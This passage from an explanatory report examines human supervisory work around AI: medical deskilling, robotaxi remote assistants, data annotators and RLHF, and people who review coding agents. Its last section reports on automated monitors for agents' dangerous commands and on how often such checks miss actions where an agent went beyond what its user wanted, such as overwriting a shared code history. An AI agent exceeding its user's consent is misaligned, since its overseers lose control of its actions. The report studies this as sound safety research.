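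The Norwegian study does not directly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish endoscopists were switching between AI and unaided work, sometimes from one day to the next, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether by the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a loss of attention better than a loss of skill, and skill built over decades of practice seems unlikely to disappear within three months anyway. A temporary effect would still matter to a hospital whose software failed during a working day.

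Okumura and colleagues reported more encouraging results from a single centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Over three years they found no decline in unaided detection, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence against deskilling. That is too strong, because the research team included developers of the software and doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial also wrongly says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in that study were very experienced.

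### Learning to read images with AI

The results for trainees may matter more for the future of the job than those for experienced doctors. The seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI and 39.5 percent with it. After the researchers removed the AI, the rate was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from the starting level once they had adjusted for the mix of patients. The first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and trainees might have been expected to improve in that time even without AI. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so there is no way to tell whether AI slowed their learning.

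Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that radiologists can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. To build that understanding, hospitals could have residents read scans before they see the AI's answer, or set aside cases for them to read without it, though this would slow the work somewhat. Smithsonian magazine reports that in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no formal training in AI.

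A doctor who began a radiology residency in 2016, against Hinton's advice, could have qualified by about 2022 and entered a profession with rising pay and thousands of vacancies. One who begins in 2026 will qualify in the early 2030s and may work into the 2060s, probably with software that reads most scans better than any radiologist does today. Hospitals will find it harder to teach that doctor to catch the software's mistakes, because the scans that residents used to learn on are the ones the software can most easily report without a radiologist.

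## Safety drivers and remote assistants for robotaxis

Driverless cars created two supervisory jobs. A safety driver sits at the wheel while the software drives, and must take over if it is about to cause an accident. A remote assistant works in an office, sometimes on another continent, and helps when the software cannot determine how to proceed, for instance at an unusual road closure. Most remote assistants cannot steer the car. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, carries passengers without safety drivers and has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time.

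### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the probable cause was that the driver failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She was streaming a television show. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

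The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk in front of the car. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, to avoid hard stops for false alarms, and to rely on the driver instead. It did not alert the driver when that second began. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

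Uber's cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times herself. The company expected her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake the whole time. She deliberately broke the rules by streaming a television show, so her case differs from the vigilance decrement seen in laboratory volunteers who were trying to pay attention. But the NTSB considered such distraction a typical result of supervising a system that rarely fails. Uber could have caught it with the camera pointed at the driver, though supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. She had received a performance award a few months earlier.

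About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two and installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also began leaving the Volvo's standard emergency braking on during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements, so it would probably have been a better backup than the safety driver.

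### How companies emptied the driver's seat

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, after years of testing with safety drivers. The NTSB had complained the year before that Arizona did not review companies' test plans for safety, so the decision to offer rides without safety drivers depended largely on Waymo's own evidence.

California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. The state's utilities commission decides who may carry paying passengers. In June 2022, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who lives there, recalls that during 2022 and most of 2023 the streets were full of Waymo and Cruise cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Permission does not extend automatically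 to new places. After the DMV approved a larger operating area in November 2025, Waymo had to submit an updated passenger safety plan to the commission.

Chinese internet company Baidu moved its safety drivers out of the car before it reduced their number. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Beijing had allowed the company to test five cars with nobody at the wheel and five safety drivers ready to control them remotely. Robotics & Automation News (2022) reported that Baidu won permits for commercial driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. The company was soon running more than 50 driverless taxis in Wuhan, according to China Daily.

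Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Texas required no state permit when the service opened. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025 but put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks because Paccar, the truck manufacturer, asked for one. Aurora said the observer was not needed for safety. A supplier can therefore keep a supervisor in place even when the law does not require one and the operator does not want one.

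Some safety drivers have moved to the newer job of remote assistant. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, reports that Aurora has retrained former vehicle operators with commercial licences for this role.

### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies, including Aurora and Waymo, about remote assistance. Waymo replied that its assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watch them. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the system assigns each request to an assistant certified for that kind. The assistant might check whether a passenger has left the car dirty or suggest a path around an obstacle. Assistants usually reply within seconds, but the car often resolves the problem first. The software can also reject the advice.

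Remote assistants mostly avoid the difficulty of staying alert while nothing happens, because they work through a stream of requests. But they can help only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software in Tempe detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to consult anyone.

Other companies give remote staff more control than Waymo does. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, for instance to move it out of a dangerous position. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis*, which describes rides in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, reports that Baidu's staff steer, brake and accelerate using controls like those in a car. These workers need driving skills, while Waymo's mainly need to interpret a scene quickly.

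Robotaxis can also act on bad advice from remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A separate US team at Waymo handles collisions, the police and towing. The other six companies employ their assistants in the United States. US companies publish little about pay, though Aurora says its remote staff receive benefits and can earn bonuses and shares. In Wuhan, a Baidu safety operator interviewed in Sixth Tone's *On the Go* had made 200 to 300 yuan (roughly $28 to $42) a day after fuel as a ride-hailing driver.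 He earned about the same at Baidu, but with insurance and steadier work. He tested cars on the road, so the figure may not apply to Baidu's remote staff.

### How many cars each assistant supports

The published supervision ratios count different things.

| Operator | Date | Cars per remote worker | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 2023 guideline | At most 3 | A limit set by the government, not Baidu's actual staffing |
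| Cruise | November 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars in operation per assistant |
| Pony.ai | Early 2025 | 20 | The company's own figure, given to investors |
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | All cars in the fleet per assistant on duty |
| Tesla | March 2026 | Not disclosed | — |

Cruise's figure comes from a statement to CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars would therefore have been busy for 30 to 80 percent of a shift. Cruise needed the remaining time to answer more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds.

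At about the same time, the New York Times reported a much higher figure of 1.5 operations workers per car, in a passage quoted by Nexa (2023). The two figures are compatible because the higher one covers the whole operations staff. Cruise had about 200 cars in San Francisco, which implies about 300 workers. At one assistant per 15 to 20 cars, only 10 to 13 of those workers would have been answering requests at any moment.

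Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty, which works out to about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo told Markey that its actual ratio was confidential. The calculated ratio overstates Waymo's lead over Cruise, because many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any given time. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they average 15 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights, about 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 per assistant. Waymo may therefore be only slightly ahead of where Cruise was in 2023.

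Employment depends heavily on the ratio of cars to remote staff. Under the Chinese guideline, a fleet of 10,000 cars would need at least 3,333 remote staff on duty at a time, which would take about 18,000 full-time workers to cover every hour of the year. At Waymo's ratio, it would need about 230 on duty and 1,300 full-time workers.

These averages work only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and some blocked traffic while they waited. A fleet-wide failure at Baidu also left many cars stationary in the road at once, according to AutoTechInsight's *Baidu robo-taxi system failure in Wuhan, China disrupts traffic, raises safety concerns*. Companies can call in more assistants or let the cars pull over on their own, but if they staff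 for average demand, responses will be slow when many cars need help at once.

### Rules that require a remote human

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require safety staff to ride in autonomous vehicles, but let driverless taxis use remote staff instead. CGTN (2024) reports that there must be at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis. Under this ratio, jobs grow with the fleet, whereas a reactor's crew is fixed. An analyst quoted by Human Progress attributes the ratio to concern about traffic safety and job losses among taxi drivers, and says that China has since loosened it. The Chinese company Pony.ai was aiming for 30 cars per remote worker by the end of 2025. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that from July 2027 China will also require autonomous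 vehicles to have a way for people to override and deactivate them, but this requirement does not in itself create jobs.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to keep a communication link with a remote operator and to train the operators, but it sets no ratio of operators to cars. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has called for federal oversight and objects particularly to Waymo's use of assistants without US driving licences. Requiring US licences might move jobs from the Philippines to the United States without increasing their number.

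### Whether setbacks bring supervisors back

Waymo's safety record makes it hard to argue for putting drivers back everywhere. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Those cars had remote help available, so the figure does not show how safe they would be without it.

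On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the DMV considered the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

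Waymo will continue testing on freeways with safety drivers ("trained autonomous specialists"), according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). But it paused passenger rides there instead of putting someone at the wheel, presumably because paying a driver would remove most of the cost advantage over an ordinary taxi.

Cruise had a more serious setback in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars, which pinned her underneath. According to Fortune (2023), California officials said Cruise had left out key facts about the accident, and the DMV revoked its licences. Cruise resumed testing in other states in 2024 with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Uber, Cruise and Waymo brought supervisors back for testing, and kept them only until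 each company regained permission or confidence, or gave up.

### The jobs around the cars

Robotaxis still need people to clean, charge and repair them, and to recover them when they get stuck. Waymo told Markey that it was creating thousands of US jobs, including for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and professional drivers who validate the technology, but it gave no figures by occupation. At Cruise's ratio of 1.5 operations workers per car, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 4,500 workers, though a larger and more mature fleet probably needs fewer per car. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty at all hours takes about 380 full-time workers, while covering Waymo's weekly mileage with human drivers at 15 miles an hour would take about 8,700.

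Most depot jobs are not supervisory, and they depend on the number of cars and how far they drive, so better software does little to reduce them. The number of remote assistants also depends on requests per mile, which Waymo says have fallen materially and expects to keep falling. Waymo will therefore need more assistants only if its mileage grows faster than its request rate falls. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. It uses plans reviewed by remote staff as training data so that its cars will need less help.

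Yet companies may have little reason to eliminate the last assistants. Vogt said in 2023 that Cruise would not save much by reducing remote help below 2 to 4 percent of driving time. At an assumed $30 an hour, Waymo's 70 assistants would add about 88 cents to the cost of each of its 400,000 weekly rides. Assistants also do some work that doesn't arise from the software's uncertainty. After a collision, someone has to speak to the passengers and police and arrange a tow truck, and better driving reduces that work only by preventing collisions.

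## Data annotators and human raters of AI output

Annotators' whole job is to produce training data, which robotaxi companies collect as a by-product of remote assistance. An annotator might draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Better-paid annotators write solutions to professional problems, such as a tax question, and a rubric, or list of criteria, for grading other answers to the same question.

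AI developers need this work because a language model first learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. This process gives it a lot of knowledge but does not favour correct answers over ones that merely resemble what people write online. Annotators provide examples of good answers and judge which of the model's own answers are better.

### How ratings become a training signal

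The standard way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. They fitted the scores so that

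chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If the reward model gives two responses, A and B, equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. That chance rises to about 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 88 percent if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' actual choices as closely as possible.

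InstructGPT then answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because training without it tends to produce odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

This last stage used about 256,000 answers, and contractors rated none of them during training, so people checked only a tiny share of the output even in 2022. Annotators' employment therefore depends on how many new judgements developers want to buy, not on how much text AI models produce. Contractors also agreed with one another in only about 73 percent of comparisons, a low standard for any replacement to meet.

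### From crowds to specialists

The first large annotation workforces were anonymous crowds who earned a few cents per item. Between 2008 and 2010, about 49,000 people in 167 countries sorted photographs for ImageNet, the collection of labelled images behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s. They worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and several people voted on each image to cancel out mistakes.

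Rating chatbots' answers required people who could check facts and write well. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters to Google. It started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and expanded the group to almost 2,000, according to a Guardian investigation reposted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Most of the early recruits were teachers. Six months after one rater joined, the company cut her time per task from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Google also told raters to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and to rate the parts they understood. One rater had to check answers about astrophysics, a subject he knew nothing about.

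Developers have since turned to specialists. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these workers, attributes the change to a fear that chatbots trained on ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code by running it. No such test existed for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for such work.

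Many of those professionals work through Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. A writer who uses the name Katya joined several hundred people on one of its projects. They made up questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers and wrote detailed rubrics listing what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other contractors then reviewed it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing such rubrics to designing the bar exam.

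Pay has risen with the skill that developers look for.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Small online tasks on Mechanical Turk (2018 study) | About $2, median |
| Labelling abusive text in Kenya for an OpenAI supplier (2021–2022) | $1.32 to $2 |
| Rating Google's AI answers in the United States (2025) | From $16, or from $21 for super raters |
| Specialist work for Mercor (January 2026) | $86, average |
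| Legal work that recruiters advertised (October 2026) | Up to $400 |

The Mechanical Turk figure comes from Hara and colleagues, the Kenyan figure from Time magazine, and the Mercor average from the company's website, as quoted by Fortune (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the lawyers' rate, which is an advertised maximum and so is weak evidence of typical earnings.

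Spending on specialists has grown very fast. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue was $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million a year later and $3 billion at the end of October 2026. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Investors valued its rival Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, and Meta paid about $14 billion that year for 49 percent of Scale AI. Revenue at Appen, an Australian company that built its business on crowds of part-time workers, fell from $447 million in 2021 to about $235 million in 2024, partly because Google ended its contract.

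Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the company's network earn money training AI models. Few of them can be working many hours. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances. With revenue of $3 billion a year and pay of $86 an hour, that share would cover about 23 million hours of work. This is enough for roughly 14,500 full-time workers at 1,600 hours a year, but less than five hours a year for each of five million people.

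### AI feedback, model graders and automatic checks

*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, December 2022) described a way to replace some human raters with a model. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model. The comparing model supplied about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, and people still supplied about 135,000 on helpfulness. The method therefore took over the part of the job that exposes raters to the most disturbing material.

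In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested more directly whether AI preferences could replace human ones. They trained one model to summarise text using human preferences and another using an AI model's preferences. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 73 percent of the time, and the second model's 71 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human ones.

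Developers also use models to grade finished answers. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two chatbot answers was better 85 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. But GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers and could be swayed by which answer came first. These biases are worse for training than ordinary human disagreement, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of ratings and consistent biases do not.

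Rubrics reduce this problem by giving the grader narrower questions. HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, uses more than 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. One criterion might be that the answer includes advice to call an ambulance. A model checks each answer against the criteria, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched each other. Any developer can use the criteria to grade any number of answers without more work from the physicians.

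When a program can check answers, developers may need hardly any human judgement. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks for correct answers and the required format. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought back some human-edited examples and preference training for the version it released for general use.

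Companies are now extending automatic checks to office work. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. If the task is to correct an invoice, a program can check the simulated accounts to see whether the agent succeeded. A person still has to design the task and decide what counts as success, but doesn't have to rate each attempt.

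### What laboratories still pay people for

Leading laboratories do not publish how much of their training signal comes from people, so outsiders have to infer it from what the laboratories buy. OpenAI still uses human raters on a large scale. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, checking among other things that the chatbot doesn't flatter users or present itself as human.

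Anthropic uses a much longer constitution than the 2022 list and has its models generate training data from it. But it is still one of Mercor's top customers, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers' raters help measure how well its systems work and that their ratings do not directly affect its models. By that description, the work is more evaluation than training, though developers usually try to fix the weaknesses they measure.

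The remaining work is mostly writing difficult problems and rubrics, rating qualities that are a matter of taste, and checking whether automatic graders can be trusted. Human ratings need checking too. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between a third and almost half of Mechanical Turk workers had used a chatbot on a summarising task. Cox reports that employers have dismissed contractors on OpenAI's projects for using chatbots, and that other contractors review their work for signs of it, such as repetitive wording or suspicious speed. The reviewers are not allowed to use AI or software that claims to detect it. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

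### Who has lost work

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 data annotators, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). They were generalists and made up about a third of the annotation team. The company said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, and in early 2026 it was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians. More layoffs followed in March. In June, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had paused hiring of specialists.

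That pause is weak evidence that specialists are no longer needed. Insiders expected it to be temporary and blamed it on a personnel department overwhelmed by applicants, according to Bhowmik's *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (2026). Days later the team still included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). But xAI had about 1,500 annotators before the 2025 cut, so it does not seem to have replaced every generalist with a specialist.

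GlobalLogic began rolling layoffs at the start of 2025, and by September it had roughly 1,500 raters of all kinds working on Google's products. Wired reported that more than 200 had lost their jobs the month before, and that internal documents suggested the company was using raters' work to build a system that would rate answers automatically. The raters were also in a dispute over pay and conditions, so automation may not fully explain the layoffs.

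Other annotators lost work for commercial reasons. Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, after Meta's investment in the company drove away some of Meta's competitors. In November, Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta with more than 5,000 contractors. The contractors said Mercor then offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Meta later stopped working with Mercor altogether because of a data breach in spring 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). These job losses are hard to count because a company doesn't have to announce a layoff when it lets a contractor's project lapse.

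Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, have faced similar pressure. In their first reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, in 2023, YouTube listed 16,974 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294, though the companies counted them differently. When TikTok put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025, it said that automation accounted for more than 85 percent of its removals. The Digital Services Act protects a small part of the work by barring platforms from deciding users' complaints about removals by automated means alone. AI developers have no comparable duty to have people rate their training data, so annotators keep their jobs only while developers think their judgements are worth paying for.

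### Whether the ladder has a top

On an optimistic reading of this history, each task is temporary but the occupation continues with more skilled work. Once models can label photographs, developers pay people to rate answers, and once models can rate answers, developers pay lawyers to write rubrics. Foody expects this to continue because, he argues, more than 800 occupations in the United States include tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated models, and every company has its own procedures and standards that models have not been trained on. He sells this service and so has an interest in the prediction, but his revenue so far supports it.

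Work for increasingly expert raters may still run out. Growing revenue is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because developers can reuse rubrics and practice environments. If a good set of tests for each of the 800 occupations took 10,000 hours of expert work, all of them would take eight million hours, about a third of what Mercor could buy in a year at its October revenue. The true figure could easily be ten times higher, but even then the initial work would end within a few years, and employment would depend on how often the tests needed replacing. A test becomes useless for training once models get full marks on it, and fewer people are able to write a harder one. Changes in law or medical practice also make tests obsolete, and ordinary practitioners could help to update those.

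Mercor's forecasts, as 茄子 reports them, are mixed news for contractors. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 percent of revenue instead of two thirds, so revenue would have to grow by half to keep their total pay the same. Mercor also expects the makers of large AI models, which supplied 91 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, to supply less than a third by 2030. Banks and other businesses would make up much of the difference. But if these customers mainly want to test agents on their own procedures, their existing employees may be the best people to write the tests.

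Changes in pay fit the idea that each level of this work is temporary. Average rates have risen because developers buy more skilled work. But the one reported change in pay for similar work was a cut of about a quarter, on Mercor's projects for Meta. The contracts are also short. Fortune reports that Mercor's projects last weeks or months. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed.

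High hourly pay has not made this a full-time occupation for most people. Around the start of 2026, Mercor was paying out about $2 million a day and had roughly 30,000 contractors. That averages about $24,000 a year each, or five to six hours a week at the average hourly rate, though some contractors work 40 hours or more. Lower-paid raters earn similar amounts by working longer hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The problems it lists include unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access to work.

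The occupation has lasted so far mostly because annotation firms have hired different people to do it. Labelling more text would not have qualified a worker in Nairobi earning $2 an hour for the work of a lawyer earning $400 an hour. The specialists learned their judgement by practising law, medicine or finance, so the firms depend on those professions to keep training beginners. If AI takes over the work that beginners learn from, the firms may find fewer experts to hire just as their customers need harder tests.

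## People who review the work of AI agents

Annotators check AI output so that a developer can improve a model, while programmers who work with AI agents check it because they intend to use it and their employers expect them to take responsibility if it fails. Software engineering has the best data on this kind of supervision because programmers adopted agents early and the tools record what people approve, reject and interrupt.

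Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A programmer describes the fault to an agent, explains what a correct fix must do, and may ask for a plan first. The agent searches the code, edits several files and runs tests. It may ask permission before running a risky command, such as deleting old payment records. The programmer then reads the changes and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually has to approve before it goes live. If the shop still charges customers twice, the programmer has to explain why.

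Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Huxiu's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished. The agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average.

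For most software, no law requires a person to check the code that AI agents write. Even the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to review their custom code before release, allows automated reviews. Companies have people review code mainly because faults are expensive, so they can cut back on human review as soon as they think doing so is safe.

### More output than people can read

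In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also comparing the hours that agents and people work. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had worked less than the people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports six agent hours for every employee hour in August, counting only interactive agents. These figures can be read as rough supervision ratios, but an agent can do far more or far less work in an hour than a person does.

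Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and the whole week if that output doubled. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees instead turn to "meta-work", which means monitoring the agents as a group and building tools that show what they are doing.

Measurements of the time people spend on review are older. In early 2025 the research group METR recorded the screens of experienced open-source programmers and found that they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when they could use AI. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, published data that year on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and their reviews took 91 percent longer. Review time can include waiting, so reviews may have taken longer because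 pull requests sat in a queue rather than because people read them more carefully. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways that affect both numbers.

### Approving one step at a time

Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands that could change something. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a command.

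People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts an Anthropic study, reports that new users interrupt the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to watching and occasionally intervening. They may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt.

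Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a much steeper decline than Mackworth found in people watching a clock. An automated check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

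The testers had no data of their own at risk, so programmers working on a real system might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting agents run longer without interruption. Still, people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the automated check.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

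In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and small-team subscribers, but large business customers still had to switch it on themselves. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option that passes the final approval of certain actions to a separate reviewing agent, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

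Claude Code now goes back to prompting the user to approve actions only if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Like a Waymo remote assistant, the user depends on the software to detect problems.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an automated check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a shared history of the code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

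Users are much more critical of plans than of commands. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, probably because a plan shows whether the agent is going to do what they want, and they are better placed than any model to judge that. Judging whether a command is dangerous takes technical knowledge and steady attention, both of which software can supply. This may explain why companies automated the approval of individual steps but left people to set the task.

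### Judging a finished answer

An automated check for dangerous commands does not show whether the finished work is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people judge this. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and records its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

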